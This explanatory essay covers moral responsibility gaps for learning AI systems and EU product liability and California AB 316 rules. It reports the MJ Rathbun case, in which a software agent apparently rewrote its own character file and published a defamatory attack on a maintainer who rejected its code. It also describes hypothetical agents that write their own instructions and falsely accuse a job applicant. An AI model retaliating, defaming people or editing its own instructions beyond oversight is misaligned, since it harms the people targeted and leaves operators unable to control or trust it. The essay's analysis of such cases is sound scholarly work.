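Suppose the reruns show that the recruitment agent accused the applicant because of an instruction it had written for itself. No engineer wrote that instruction, and the recruiter did not know it existed. The applicant may still get compensation, but she may also want to know who did wrong. Some philosophers think that in cases like hers, nobody may have done wrong.

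### Matthias's argument

The term "responsibility gap" comes from Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, whose argument runs as follows:

1. People are morally responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it and could foresee what it would do.
2. When a machine changes its own rules while in use, its makers and operators can't control or foresee everything it does.
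3. The machine is not morally responsible either.
4. So nobody is morally responsible for some of the harm that such machines do.

Matthias focuses mostly on the loss of control and assumes that the machine is not responsible. He explains that an ordinary machine's operating manual divides responsibility between operator and manufacturer by listing what the machine will do. The operator is responsible for the result if the machine behaves as described, and the manufacturer is responsible if it doesn't. For example, someone who burns down a house with a candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

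A learning machine can cause harm without fitting either description. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The lift learns by trial and error and has to make some errors to improve, so this error doesn't make it defective. Its maker may be able to prove that it will eventually keep average waits as short as possible, but could not have predicted or prevented this particular wait. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the maker for it. He thinks society can't realistically give up such machines, so it has to find a way to deal with the gap in its moral practice and laws.

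The argument is strongest for machines that modify themselves. It is weaker for locked systems, because people approve each version.

### Sparrow's autonomous weapons

In *Killer Robots*, Sparrow (2007) applies similar reasoning to war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons. The aircraft has not malfunctioned. It has recognised that the soldiers want to surrender, and perhaps calculated that guarding them would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would face trial for a war crime.

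Sparrow considers who could be held responsible. The programmers are to blame if they were negligent, but they may have warned the army that the weapon could attack the wrong targets. A weapon that learns from experience will also make choices its programmers did not predict, so blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do. Commanders answer for artillery shells that land off target, and Sparrow accepts that the commander who sent the aircraft could likewise answer for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But he thinks it is unfair to blame the commander once a weapon really chooses its own targets. He also rules out the machine, because responsibility implies that punishment could be appropriate, and he doubts that a machine could suffer in a way that would make shutting it down a punishment.

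Sparrow concludes that armies should not use such weapons, because a war can be just only if somebody can answer for the deaths in it. Matthias's argument does not include this premise. Sparrow's argument also depends on a point at which a weapon stops being like artillery and starts to choose, and he admits he can't say exactly what such a choice involves. He placed the weapons of 2007 below that point.

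Not everyone rules out holding the machine itself responsible. In *Technology with No Human Responsibility?*, Johnson (2014) discusses Thomas Hellström's proposal that robots with advanced learning could respond to praise and blame, which would make it more reasonable to hold them responsible. Johnson points out that the proposal rests on people's tendency to treat robots as responsible, which does not show that they are. Correcting a program changes its behaviour whether or not it deserves blame, so the premise that machines are not morally responsible looks secure for present machines.

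### Foreseeing the kind of harm

Sparrow explains his worry by comparing autonomous weapons with child soldiers, who act on their own but are too young to be responsible. Lauwaert and Oimann (2025) use the same comparison against him in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*. They argue that if a child soldier killed civilians, most people would hold the officer who armed the child responsible, even though the officer could no longer control what the child did.

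Lauwaert and Oimann's main example is a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car during the seizure and could not have known when it would come. But she knew that it might happen and chose to drive, so she is responsible. On this view, people need to foresee only the kind of harm to be responsible for it, which is often easy. Anyone who uses a self-driving car knows that it might hit a cyclist, or should have found out. Lauwaert and Oimann accept that there may be a gap in responsibility when nobody could have foreseen the consequences.

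Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke (2023), in *Responsibility Before Freedom*, object that knowing something could go wrong does not make a person responsible when it does. A tourist knows she might be mugged, but she is not responsible for the mugging. This is a poor comparison, because the tourist is the victim and somebody else commits the crime. A closer comparison is a healthy, careful driver who hits a child running out from behind a van. She also knew that driving can kill people, yet few would blame her. The driver with epilepsy is to blame because she took a risk she should not have taken.

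Matthias can rightly answer that foreseeing the kind of harm makes people blameworthy only if they were wrong to take the risk. For example, if a hospital carefully introduces a learning program that misses fewer cancers than its doctors do, the program may still miss one patient's cancer without anyone being at fault.

How much people could foresee also depends on how broadly we describe the harm. A fair description is more specific than "an agent might cause trouble", which everyone can foresee, but leaves out details nobody could have foreseen, such as which applicant the agent would mistake for a fraudster and when. For example, a firm that uses an agent for background checks should expect it to confuse people who share a name. Self-modification makes it harder to settle on a fair description, because an agent that gives itself a new tool can also create a new kind of risk.

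### The decision to deploy

Someone decides to release a learning machine, even if nobody controls what it learns. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021), in *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, give the example of a manager who puts a car on public roads knowing that nobody can sufficiently predict or explain its behaviour. They think the manager can be to blame for the resulting harm. Being unable to predict the car's behaviour doesn't excuse her, because she knew she couldn't when she decided to put it on the road.

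Matthias anticipates part of this objection. He accepts that a company may be responsible for selling a learning lift without advertising its dangers, but he treats this as separate from responsibility for what a particular lift does. Suppose two firms release the same agent with the same lack of care, and only one of the agents defames somebody. The firms made the same decision, and the outcomes differed only by luck. If people deserve blame only for what they control, the firm whose agent defamed somebody deserves no more blame than the other.

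Philosophers call this problem moral luck. If two people drive home equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, the pedestrian can still blame that driver, because the decision to drive was wrong. Matthias's reply therefore leaves a real gap only where the decision to deploy the machine was justified. In such cases, he says, society as a whole has accepted a risky technology because its benefits outweigh the risks.

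Matthias also argues that people have little choice, because useful machines will have to learn while they operate. Evidence since 2004 counts against this. Waymo's taxis and Fibresolve, the lung-disease system, both work with locked software. Some tasks may still need online learning, but a firm can't assume that its task is one of them. If a locked system would do the job nearly as well, the firm chose the loss of control and has to justify that choice.

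### Whether learning or people create the gap

Johnson argues that a machine's complexity could never create a responsibility gap by itself. People would have to build and release machines that nobody could understand or control, and also accept an arrangement in which nobody answered for what those machines did. They could still refuse that arrangement after releasing the machines.

Johnson supports this with research on how technologies develop. Engineers, funders, regulators and the public all influence what gets built, so greater autonomy is not inevitable. She cites a 2012 report for the US Department of Defense that favoured robots that support human decisions. People are also already held responsible for things they don't control, as under strict liability. Johnson describes an argument that engineers' professional duties make them answerable for artificial agents they can't control.

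Matthias could reply that a rule can determine who has to answer for harm but can't make it fair to blame that person. A firm could declare its newest employee responsible for everything its agents do. Injured people would then have somebody to complain to, but the employee would have done nothing wrong. Johnson says that by responsibility she means accountability, so she and Matthias are partly discussing different things. Her argument shows that people don't have to accept a gap in accountability, but not that somebody always deserves blame.

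It does, however, weaken Matthias's claim that makers inevitably lose control, because much of the loss here came from the recruitment firm's decision about what to let its agent do. The firm could have tested the agent's changes for accuracy as well as speed, or asked a person to read each one.

### Taking responsibility without being at fault

Someone might still take responsibility when nobody is at fault. Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose that a person accept responsibility in advance for whatever an autonomous weapon does, as a condition of holding a prestigious office such as a general's. Goetze, in *Mind the Gap*, uses the term "moral entanglement" for a tie that can make it right for people to take responsibility without being at fault. Similarly, if a lorry driver killed a child through no fault of his own, we would think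 badly of him if he felt no more involved than a passer-by.

Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke call the general's promise a form of scapegoating, because it picks someone to blame when no one is actually responsible. They add that such a promise wouldn't work for self-driving cars, whose users hold no high office. The charge seems too strong if the general had a free choice, because she has not been treated unfairly. But Matthias can say that her promise doesn't make her blameworthy. She has agreed to explain, apologise and perhaps resign, which are parts of accountability.

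Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke start instead from rights. In their view, nobody may act freely in society without a duty to respect other people's freedom, and machines can't have such a duty. A machine therefore has no right to act on its own. It may act only under the right of the person who uses it for some purpose, and that person is responsible for what it does. The two argue that holding users responsible would encourage careful use and indirectly push companies to make safer machines. The view fits someone who sets up a software agent and runs it, but it is much less convincing for a robotaxi passenger, who controls little more than the destination.

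### Responsibility of organisations

A company may have had the control and knowledge that each of its employees lacked. One engineer gave the recruitment agent permission to edit its instructions, another wrote a gate that tested only speed, and a manager told recruiters to check each report quickly. Perhaps none of them could have foreseen the false accusation, but the firm as a whole had all the facts.

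Matthias's defenders can object that this moves the blame without justifying it. Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke warn that collective responsibility can fall on members who were neither careless nor malicious, and that sharing responsibility among everyone may in practice leave nobody responsible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci add that companies and bureaucracies created responsibility gaps long before machine learning did. When many people each contribute a little to a harm, each may have a good excuse, which is known as the problem of many hands.

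Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a true responsibility gap, in which nobody is responsible, from the problem of working out how much each of several responsible people contributed. The second problem arose when the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crewman was asleep and had left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the captain had no warning lights. A record of who changed what could help people work out each person's contribution, but they couldn't use it to find a guilty person if there was none.

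We can blame a firm without blaming everyone who works there. A firm can understand a criticism, answer it and change how it approves updates, which is much of what we want from a person we blame. But it can't feel guilt, so people who think blame requires guilt will say the responsibility gap remains.

### Whether a gap would matter

Some philosophers accept that there will be responsibility gaps but deny that these are a serious problem. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss a 2016 argument by Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller, who point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everybody took reasonable care. People accept that nobody is to blame for such accidents. Simpson and Müller would accept the same for harm done by robots, provided that the risk is as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it.

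Mirzaeighazi and Stenseke object to this kind of argument by pointing out that an employee who makes fewer mistakes than her colleagues is no less to blame when she does something wrong. But this comparison works only if the machine's failure is a wrong rather than an accident, which is the point in dispute. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a better objection, about who sets the acceptable level of risk. If engineers set it, they may sincerely believe they did everything anyone could expect, while informed outsiders disagree.

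Lauwaert and Oimann consider what blame is for. If its purpose is to prevent further harm, a programmer may be able to do that by repairing the machine, without anyone being punished. If its purpose is to show that the victim matters, people can do that in other ways, such as holding a funeral. But somebody needs a reason to make the repair, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci worry that people who can regularly escape blame will put less effort into safety.

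### Four gaps instead of one

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think the debate has treated several problems as one. They distinguish four kinds of responsibility, each of which can be absent for its own reasons. The table applies their distinctions to the recruitment agent.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who deserves blame for the harm | Nobody at the firm could reasonably have foreseen or prevented the false accusation |
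| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own actions to one another | The recruiter can't tell the applicant why she passed on the report |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to citizens | A state job centre uses the agent, and the contractor that built it will not disclose how it works |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm, and are able and willing to fulfil it | The engineers see their job as making checks faster, and think accuracy is somebody else's concern |

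Matthias's argument concerns only culpability. A manager could be plainly careless, and so culpable, while the firm is still unable to tell the applicant what happened. A firm may also explain everything and turn out to be blameless. Active responsibility, unlike the others, comes before the harm. If engineers had taken the risk of false reports seriously, they might have prevented the harm.

These distinctions also show why one remedy is rarely enough. Software that explains its outputs may help the recruiter, but it doesn't give the engineers a sense of duty. Compensation helps the applicant, but a rich firm can treat it as a running cost.

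### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose to address all four gaps through "meaningful human control", an idea that began in the debate about autonomous weapons. They use a version that Santoni de Sio developed with Jeroen van den Hoven in 2018. It sets two conditions for a system, which here includes the people and organisations around the machine:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts around it.
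- **Tracing:** for each relevant action, at least one person involved in designing, developing or using the system understands what it can and can't do. That person also recognises that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role.

Neither the tracking condition nor the tracing condition requires anyone to steer the machine. A self-driving car in a dedicated lane, with readable signs and little unexpected traffic, might meet both without a supervisor. Constant supervision may still fail the tracing condition if the supervisor doesn't understand the machine or can't react in time. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci doubt that learning systems can meet the tracking condition if they reprogram themselves and nobody can show that the changes follow the reasons of their designers and users. An update gate and a provenance record could help show that they do, at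 least for changes written in text.

The conditions are more useful for designing a system than for judging a past accident. If nobody met the tracing condition, the system was badly arranged, but we still have to decide whom to blame for that. Much of the detail, including how to check the conditions in practice, remains for future work.

### Blame on the nearest human

The tracing condition is partly meant to prevent scapegoating. In 2019 the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish used the term "moral crumple zone" for the person who tends to be blamed when an automated system fails because they were closest to it, even if they had little control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the passengers, but the operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the 1979 Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the 2009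 loss of Air France flight 447. In both, public attention focused on the operators or pilots, although the design of the controls and automation had contributed.

A few case histories can't show how often this happens. The Tempe crash fits the pattern Elish describes, since prosecutors charged the operator but not Uber. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that Uber was also partly to blame, for testing features on public roads before they were safe, as were the Arizona authorities, who allowed the tests to attract technology companies. The pattern can distort how blame is shared even when the nearest human deserves some of it, as the Tempe operator did.

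In the invented recruitment case, that human is the recruiter who opened the report for eight seconds and marked it "checked". She could have looked longer, but the firm decided how many reports she had to check.

### The MJ Rathbun case

Scott Shambaugh is a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts. In February 2026 he turned down a small performance improvement from a software agent called MJ Rathbun. According to *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he was following a policy that required human contribution. Willison (2026) reported in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent responded with a link to a blog post it had published, which accused him of prejudice. The post was about 1,100 words long and contained invented facts.

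Shambaugh investigated the case on his blog, The Shamblog. His post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* reproduces an anonymous statement from the agent's operator, who called the project a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. He had told the agent to find projects, submit changes and blog frequently about its work. When it reported comments from other people, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He said he did not order the attack or read it before publication. When the agent told him about the complaints, he wrote only "you should act more professional". He left it running for six days after the attack was published. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes his apology, which applied only "if" the experiment had harmed Shambaugh.

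The agent ran on OpenClaw, which gives each agent a text file about its character. This agent's file described it as a "scientific programming God" and contained instructions not to stand down, to push back when necessary, to champion free speech and not to be "an asshole". The file ended with an invitation, which came from OpenClaw's default file, for the agent to update the file as it learned who it was. An earlier line contained a request to tell the user about any change. The operator could not say when the lines about standing down and free speech had been added or changed.

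Shambaugh estimated how likely each explanation was. The last column of the table gives what the operator would be responsible for under each.

| What happened | Shambaugh's estimate | Main evidence | What the operator is responsible for |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and published the attack without instruction or approval | 75% | The account was active day and night for 59 hours, and the research and writing were too fast for a person | Releasing the agent with almost no supervision, and leaving it running afterwards |
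| The operator ordered or approved the attack | 20% | He could message the agent throughout, nobody can verify his statement, and he stayed silent for six days | The attack itself, and lying about it |
| A person wrote the attack while posing as an agent | 5% | No attack of this kind had happened before, and people often pose as bots | The attack itself, if he was that person |

These are the judgements of the man the agent attacked, who had no access to its private logs. But he sets out the evidence for each possibility, and the explanation he favours puts less blame on the operator than the alternatives do. The Shamblog reports that the attack appeared eight hours into the 59-hour run. That timing is good evidence that software was doing the work, but it doesn't rule out a short message telling the agent to retaliate.

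### What the operator is responsible for

By Shambaugh's estimates, there is a one-in-four chance that a person ordered, approved or wrote the attack. If so, there is no responsibility gap, because using an agent to write an attack doesn't remove the blame any more than hiring a ghostwriter does.

If the agent acted without instruction, the operator's responsibility depends largely on who wrote the file. Some lines have spelling mistakes and sound like a person, while others resemble AI writing. Shambaugh thinks the operator probably wrote several lines and the agent added or changed others. If the operator wrote the combative ones, he told an agent to push back against people, gave it a blog and told it not to ask him before responding. He may not have intended an attack on anyone, but he took a risk he could easily have avoided, much like the driver with epilepsy.

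Matthias's argument is strongest if the agent wrote those lines itself. The operator would then not have chosen them or known about them, and they may have changed what the agent did. But unlike the lift's maker, who could not have read the lift's weights, the operator could have read this file in about a minute, because it was in plain English. Matthias accepts that people can inspect and correct machines whose rules are stored as readable symbols. The language model that acted on the file was much harder to inspect, but the operator could have required the agent to get his approval before posting anything on the blog.

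His best defence is that he could not have foreseen this kind of harm. The file contained no malicious instruction, and Shambaugh knew of no earlier attack like it. A reasonable person might have expected bad code or a rude comment, but not a researched attack on a volunteer's reputation. This reduces his blame but does not remove it, because anyone who lets an agent publish posts about its dealings with strangers without reading them first should expect that some may be false or abusive. He is responsible for harm of that kind, though he deserves less blame than if he had ordered the attack or written the combative lines.

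His conduct after the post appeared is easier to judge. Once he knew about the complaints, he could have read the post, taken it down and stopped the agent. He himself decided to leave it running for six days, and it does not matter who had edited the file.

According to a comment from the agent's account, the operator was less responsible because he gave guidance only after the incident. Shambaugh found the comment confused. The lack of earlier guidance makes the operator more responsible, just as an employer who sends out a new worker without any guidance is more responsible for what goes wrong.

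A dated provenance record would have shown who wrote each line of the file. Rerunning the agent would still have been difficult because the operator kept switching between models from several providers. Without such a record, the operator benefits from the uncertainty about who wrote what. OpenClaw's developers share some responsibility because they invited agents, in the default file, to rewrite it, but the operator chose to use that file and could have deleted the invitation.

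Shambaugh's larger obstacle is that he doesn't know who the operator is. Lauwaert and Oimann compare this kind of problem to stepping in chewing gum on the pavement, where somebody is to blame for dropping it but is long gone. The operator has given an explanation, but nobody can question him further or impose any consequence, so he is responsible without being accountable. The Decoder reports that roughly a quarter of commenters on the controversy sided with the agent and criticised Shambaugh, the only person involved whose name they knew. Shambaugh wants rules that would let people trace an agent to its operator. Laws that stop defendants from arguing that an AI acted alone would not help him until he can identify the operator.

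## Who must pay for harm under liability law

If Shambaugh identified the operator of MJ Rathbun, he could sue him. The court would decide whether the operator owed Shambaugh money, but the operator's liability need not match how much he was to blame. Most claims over harm done by machines are either fault claims or product defect claims. In a fault claim, the injured person has to prove that somebody was careless. In a product defect claim, they have to prove that a product was less safe than people are entitled to expect, and the maker can be liable however careful it was.

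In an invented case, a family buys a household robot in January 2027. It carries laundry and dishes, and learns faster routes as it works. In the autumn of 2028 it learns to save a few seconds by cutting across the top of the stairs. That November it knocks a visiting neighbour down the stairs, and she breaks her hip. Nobody programmed the shortcut, and the robot did not take it when it was new.

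### Fault, defect and a robot that learns

In a fault claim, the neighbour must show that the maker or the family failed to take reasonable care, and that this caused a kind of injury they could have foreseen. Courts often don't require that the exact events were foreseeable, so the claim could succeed even if nobody could have predicted the robot's shortcut. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), workmen left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A lamp fell in and caused an explosion that badly burned a boy. Nobody could have foreseen the explosion, but the House of Lords allowed the boy's claim because burns were a foreseeable kind of injury. A collision near stairs is just as foreseeable for a robot that chooses its own routes. The neighbour's argument would be harder to make if the robot had taught itself to use the oven and started a fire.

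She must also prove that carelessness caused her fall. The maker may never have tested how the robot learns near stairs, but the robot has since changed its routes thousands of times, and the maker can argue that a test would not have revealed the route it was taking when she fell. In a defect claim she doesn't need to prove carelessness, but she still has to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused her fall. By the time an expert examines the robot, it may have learned a different route.

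Liability also depends on the date at which the maker's care and the product are judged. Courts judge a maker's care by what a reasonable maker would have known and done at the time. Under the EU's 1985 product liability directive, whether a product was defective depended mainly on its state when the maker put it into circulation, and a maker could escape liability by proving that the defect had probably arisen later. That defence is reasonable for a ladder that rusts in a damp shed. The robot's maker could use it too, and say that its product was safe in January 2027. The neighbour could answer that the real defect was a learning program capable of adopting such a route, which was there from the start. Both descriptions fit the facts, so the outcome would depend largely on which one the court preferred.

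### What the new EU directive covers

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces the 1985 rules for products that companies first supply or put into service in the EU after 8 December 2026. The Council of the EU's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* changed the date from 9 December in the original text. The new rules therefore cover the family's robot, but the old ones still cover an identical robot sold in November 2026.

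Under the Directive, software now counts as a product, whether it runs on a device or in the cloud, and its developer counts as a manufacturer. The Directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into its own product is still liable for that product.

Information is not a product under EU product liability law, so in 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that a newspaper was not defective for telling readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. *Manufacturer's liability for continuous product learning* (Izquierdo Grau, 2026) discusses a harder case, in which someone with a fever asks a chatbot on her phone for medical advice. The phone's maker would not be liable. The chatbot is software and therefore a product, but its answer closely resembles information,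 and courts will have to decide which matters more.

Only people, not companies, can claim, and only for death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to property that is not purely for professional use, and loss of data that they do not use professionally. They cannot claim for purely financial loss, discrimination or invasion of privacy. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) concludes that companies selling software agents under their own brand will be liable without fault for harm to people, but not for money an agent loses.

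The applicant the recruitment agent wrongly accused of fraud would therefore probably get nothing under the Directive, because she lost a job offer and her reputation. She would have a better claim for defamation or under data protection law, which requires firms to keep personal data accurate and gives people a right to compensation. Shambaugh suffered the same kind of harm.

### Learned behaviour as a defect

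Under Article 7, a product is defective if it falls short of the safety that the public can rightly expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, which now explicitly include the effect of any ability to keep learning or acquire new features after sale. A recital, one of the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, adds that a maker who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour "should remain liable for behaviour that causes harm". A warning in the manual does not make an otherwise defective product safe.

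Recitals guide interpretation but do not override the articles. Although this recital, taken alone, would make the maker pay for any harm the robot learned to do, the neighbour still has to show under Article 7 that the robot was defective. If the robot had learned to carry plates a little faster and dropped one when a child ran into it, it might still have been as safe as anyone could expect, and so not defective.

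Legal scholars disagree about how to judge learned behaviour. Izquierdo Grau describes a test from Atienza Navarro, which is whether the product substantially reduces risk compared with a human doing the same job. Herbosa Martínez and Navas Navarro prefer to ask whether the maker could have avoided or reduced the behaviour by adopting a reasonable alternative. The robot might pass the first test if people carrying laundry cause more falls than robots do. It would probably fail the second, because the maker could have stopped it from learning routes across the top of the stairs.

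The second test gives the better answer here, because good average performance should not excuse leaving out a cheap precaution. But the test also brings back much of the argument about reasonable care that defect claims are meant to avoid.

Izquierdo Grau would apply the learning factor only to systems that continue to learn in use, which he calls generative AI. The label is confusing because most language models generate text with fixed weights, while a program that learns routes around a house may not generate any content. The broader wording of Article 7 works better because it would also cover an agent that writes new instructions for itself, even if its model never changes.

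### When the maker keeps control

Under Article 11, a maker is not liable if it proves that the defect probably did not exist when it placed the product on the market. The maker of a ladder can still use this defence. But a maker can't use it when the defect is due to software, a connected digital service, the lack of an update needed for safety, or a substantial modification, if that cause is within the maker's control. A maker has control if it changes the product, authorises someone else's change, or can supply software updates. The robot's maker can send updates, so proving that the robot was safe in January 2027 will not help it.

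Courts also use a later date to judge a product if its maker keeps control of it after sale. Under Article 7, they judge it as it was when it left that control. The robot was still under its maker's control when it hit the neighbour, so a court would presumably judge it as it was that day. Gerhard Wagner, whom Izquierdo Grau cites, would use the later date only for software and judge hardware as it was at sale. On his view, a court would judge a weak wheel as it was in January 2027 and the learned route as it was in November 2028.

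Izquierdo Grau considers control the crucial condition for making the manufacturer liable, because a manufacturer that can still alter a product can correct what the product has learned. Control is a better reason for liability than foresight. The manufacturer may not have foreseen in 2027 that the robot would cut across the stairs, but it could have looked for dangerous routes in 2028 and sent an update to prevent them.

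The development risk defence could matter more for learning products. A maker escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge was not advanced enough for anyone to discover the defect, either at the time of sale or while the maker had control. The standard is the most advanced knowledge accessible, so a maker can't rely on its own ignorance. The robot's maker might argue that no known test would have revealed the shortcut. That would be hard to maintain if the robot sent the company its route records, because an engineer could have seen the new route in them.

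States can remove the development risk defence, within limits. The law firm Covington (2025) lists nine states that are keeping it, including Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden, though some make exceptions for particular sectors. Finland's draft law does not include the defence, so a producer could be liable for an accident there but not for the same accident in Germany.

### Disclosure and presumptions

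The neighbour has to prove that the robot was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but the maker has most of the evidence. Under Article 9, once she has presented enough facts to make her claim plausible, a court can require the maker to disclose evidence such as the robot's route logs and update history. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court can restrict who sees trade secrets. The court can also require the maker to present technical evidence in an easily understood form.

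Article 10 then lets her prove less than she otherwise would have to:

- If the maker fails to disclose relevant evidence, the court presumes that the robot was defective. It presumes the same if the robot broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of injury, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage, as when a glass bottle explodes in normal use.
- If the robot was defective and her injury is typical of that defect, the court presumes that the defect caused it.
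- If proof is still excessively difficult despite disclosure, she needs to show only that a defect, or the causal link, is likely. The court then presumes it.

The maker can rebut any of these presumptions. A recital in the European Union Directive gives machine learning as an example of technology that can make proof excessively difficult. Under the recital, a claimant need not explain how an AI system works to show that difficulty. This may be the most useful provision in the Directive for the neighbour. She may be able to show from doorbell camera footage that the robot had started crossing behind people at the top of the stairs, but she could not show which change in its weights caused this.

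The duty to disclose evidence may not help when a system has changed, because it covers only evidence "at the defendant's disposal", and a maker that overwrote the November version no longer has it. The neighbour could call this a failure to disclose, but the maker would answer that it handed over everything it had. A court can also presume a defect if a product lacks logging that the law requires, but this will not always help, because the logging duties in the AI Act do not expressly require a record of which version acted. The neighbour would then have to rely on the rule about excessive difficulty.

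### When learning creates a new product

A product can change so much that the law treats it as new. The Directive calls this a substantial modification and defines it in two ways. Where product safety law already has a threshold, that threshold applies. For high-risk AI this leads back to the AI Act's own test, under which, according to *Recital 128*, learning that the provider fixed in advance and assessed does not count. Where safety law has no threshold, a modification is substantial if it meets two conditions:

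1. It changes the product's original performance, purpose or type in a way that the maker's initial risk assessment did not foresee.
2. It creates a new hazard, changes the nature of the hazard or increases the risk.

The shortcut meets the second condition but perhaps not the first, because the robot still carries laundry from one room to another. If the robot had learned to lift a toddler out of a cot, that change would probably meet both.

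If a maker controls the learning, classifying a change as a substantial modification affects how long the maker is liable more than whether it is liable, because it has already lost the later-defect defence. Claims normally expire ten years after the product reached the market, so claims over the robot would expire in January 2037. A substantial modification restarts the ten years, and if continuous learning caused it, the new period begins when the change happens. If the shortcut counted as a substantial modification, the maker would remain exposed until autumn 2038. Smaller updates do not restart the period.

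This rule is easy to apply to a single large update but hard to apply to gradual drift. If the robot's routes became riskier over hundreds of small steps, perhaps no single step was substantial, and nobody could say when the ten-year period restarted. Oddly, the first condition also means that the more kinds of learning a maker foresees in its risk assessment, the fewer of them can restart the period.

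Izquierdo Grau thinks a fixed limit fits badly with products that keep changing, though he accepts that ten years may be long enough because technology becomes obsolete quickly. The European Law Institute, an association of legal scholars and practitioners, proposed lifting the limit for some damage caused by machine learning, but legislators did not adopt its amendment.

The Directive could also cover some robots sold before it takes effect. If a robot sold in November 2026 substantially modifies itself in 2028 and then harms someone, the victim could argue that the robot became a new product that year and falls under the new rules.

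### If the owner controls the learning

So far the maker has controlled what the robot learns. The table adds cases in which someone else controls this, assuming that the robot was defective and that the victim is the neighbour.

| How the robot came to use the shortcut | Robot's maker | The family or other owner |
|---|---|---|
| The maker retrained the software and sent an update | Liable | Liable only if careless, under national law |
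| The robot learned it at home, and the maker could still update it | Liable | Liable only if careless |
| The family taught it the route with the maker's own teaching feature | Probably liable | Probably careless, so liable as well |
| The family installed another company's learning program without the maker's consent | Probably not liable | Liable only if careless; the other company is liable for a defect in its program |
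| A care home substantially modified the robot and put it to work | Probably not liable for the modification | Possibly liable as a manufacturer, without fault |

The teaching feature is a fairly easy case because the maker supplied it, and courts must consider how people can be expected to use a product, including predictable lapses of attention. The family's carelessness does not reduce what the maker owes the neighbour, because Article 13 does not allow a reduction for what a third party did. The maker may be able to recover some of the money from the family under national law. If the parent who taught the robot the route were injured instead, the court could reduce or refuse compensation.

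Liability is harder to settle for the outside program. A maker does not consent to a program just by making it possible to install, so the robot's maker could argue that the defect arose later and outside its control. The neighbour could reply that the maker was still able to send updates, which is enough for control under Article 4. But under a recital on this defence, software is within a maker's control only if the maker supplied or authorised it. That reading seems fairer, since otherwise the maker would be liable for any program its customers chose to install. If volunteers wrote the program and gave it away outside any business, they are not liable under the Directive either, and the neighbour can only bring a fault claim against the family.

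The family does not become a manufacturer by changing its own robot. Article 8 applies to people who substantially modify a product outside the maker's control and then, in the course of a commercial activity, supply it or put it into service. A firm that refurbishes and sells robots would qualify. A care home might, because it uses the robot in its business. Ampovska examines the same question for hospitals, where changing a medical AI system could legally make a user its manufacturer. A business treated as a manufacturer in this way can still escape liability by proving that the defect was in a part it had not modified.

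### How many states have adopted the rules

A directive binds companies only through the laws that each member state has to pass to implement it. Until a state does so, an injured person mostly has to rely on its existing law. The law firm Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that, with less than four months until the deadline, three of the 27 member states (Hungary, Croatia and Lithuania) had finished, twelve had drafts, seven had taken first steps, and five had made no known progress.

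Germany has since joined the first group. Its parliament passed the law in October, according to the press release *Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts* (2026). *Neues Produkthaftungsrecht* (Nicolas, 2026) reports that the new rules cover apps and AI systems from 9 December. The group now has at least four states, and probably more, since Reed Smith also expected the Netherlands and Slovakia to adopt their laws in the autumn.

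Other countries will be late. In November, a Swedish parliamentary committee backed a bill that would take effect on 1 January 2027 (Sveriges riksdag, *Civilutskottet säger ja till en ny produktansvarslag*, 2026). Austria's government had still not put a bill before parliament five days before the deadline (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026).

The national laws will also differ in ways the Directive may not allow. Reed Smith notes that the Finnish and Swedish proposals use less demanding wording than the Directive's "excessive difficulties", which could make it easier for claimants to benefit from the presumptions. States generally may not be stricter or more lenient than the Directive, so courts may have to decide whether these versions are valid.

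### California's ban on one defence

California has changed its law much less. AB 316, which added section 1714.46 to the state's Civil Code, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in defence that the AI caused the alleged harm autonomously. The governor approved the bill on 13 October 2025, according to LegiScan's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), and it has been in force since 1 January 2026.

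Imagine that the recruitment firm is in California. It can't defend itself by saying that the agent wrote the instruction to search the web on its own. AB 316 leaves other arguments open, including these:

- **Causation:** the agent would have made the same accusation without the new instruction.
- **Foreseeability:** no careful firm would have expected this kind of mistake.
- **Shared fault:** the employer withdrew the job offer without checking the report.

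The applicant also still has to establish her claim, because AB 316 creates no new ground for suing anybody.

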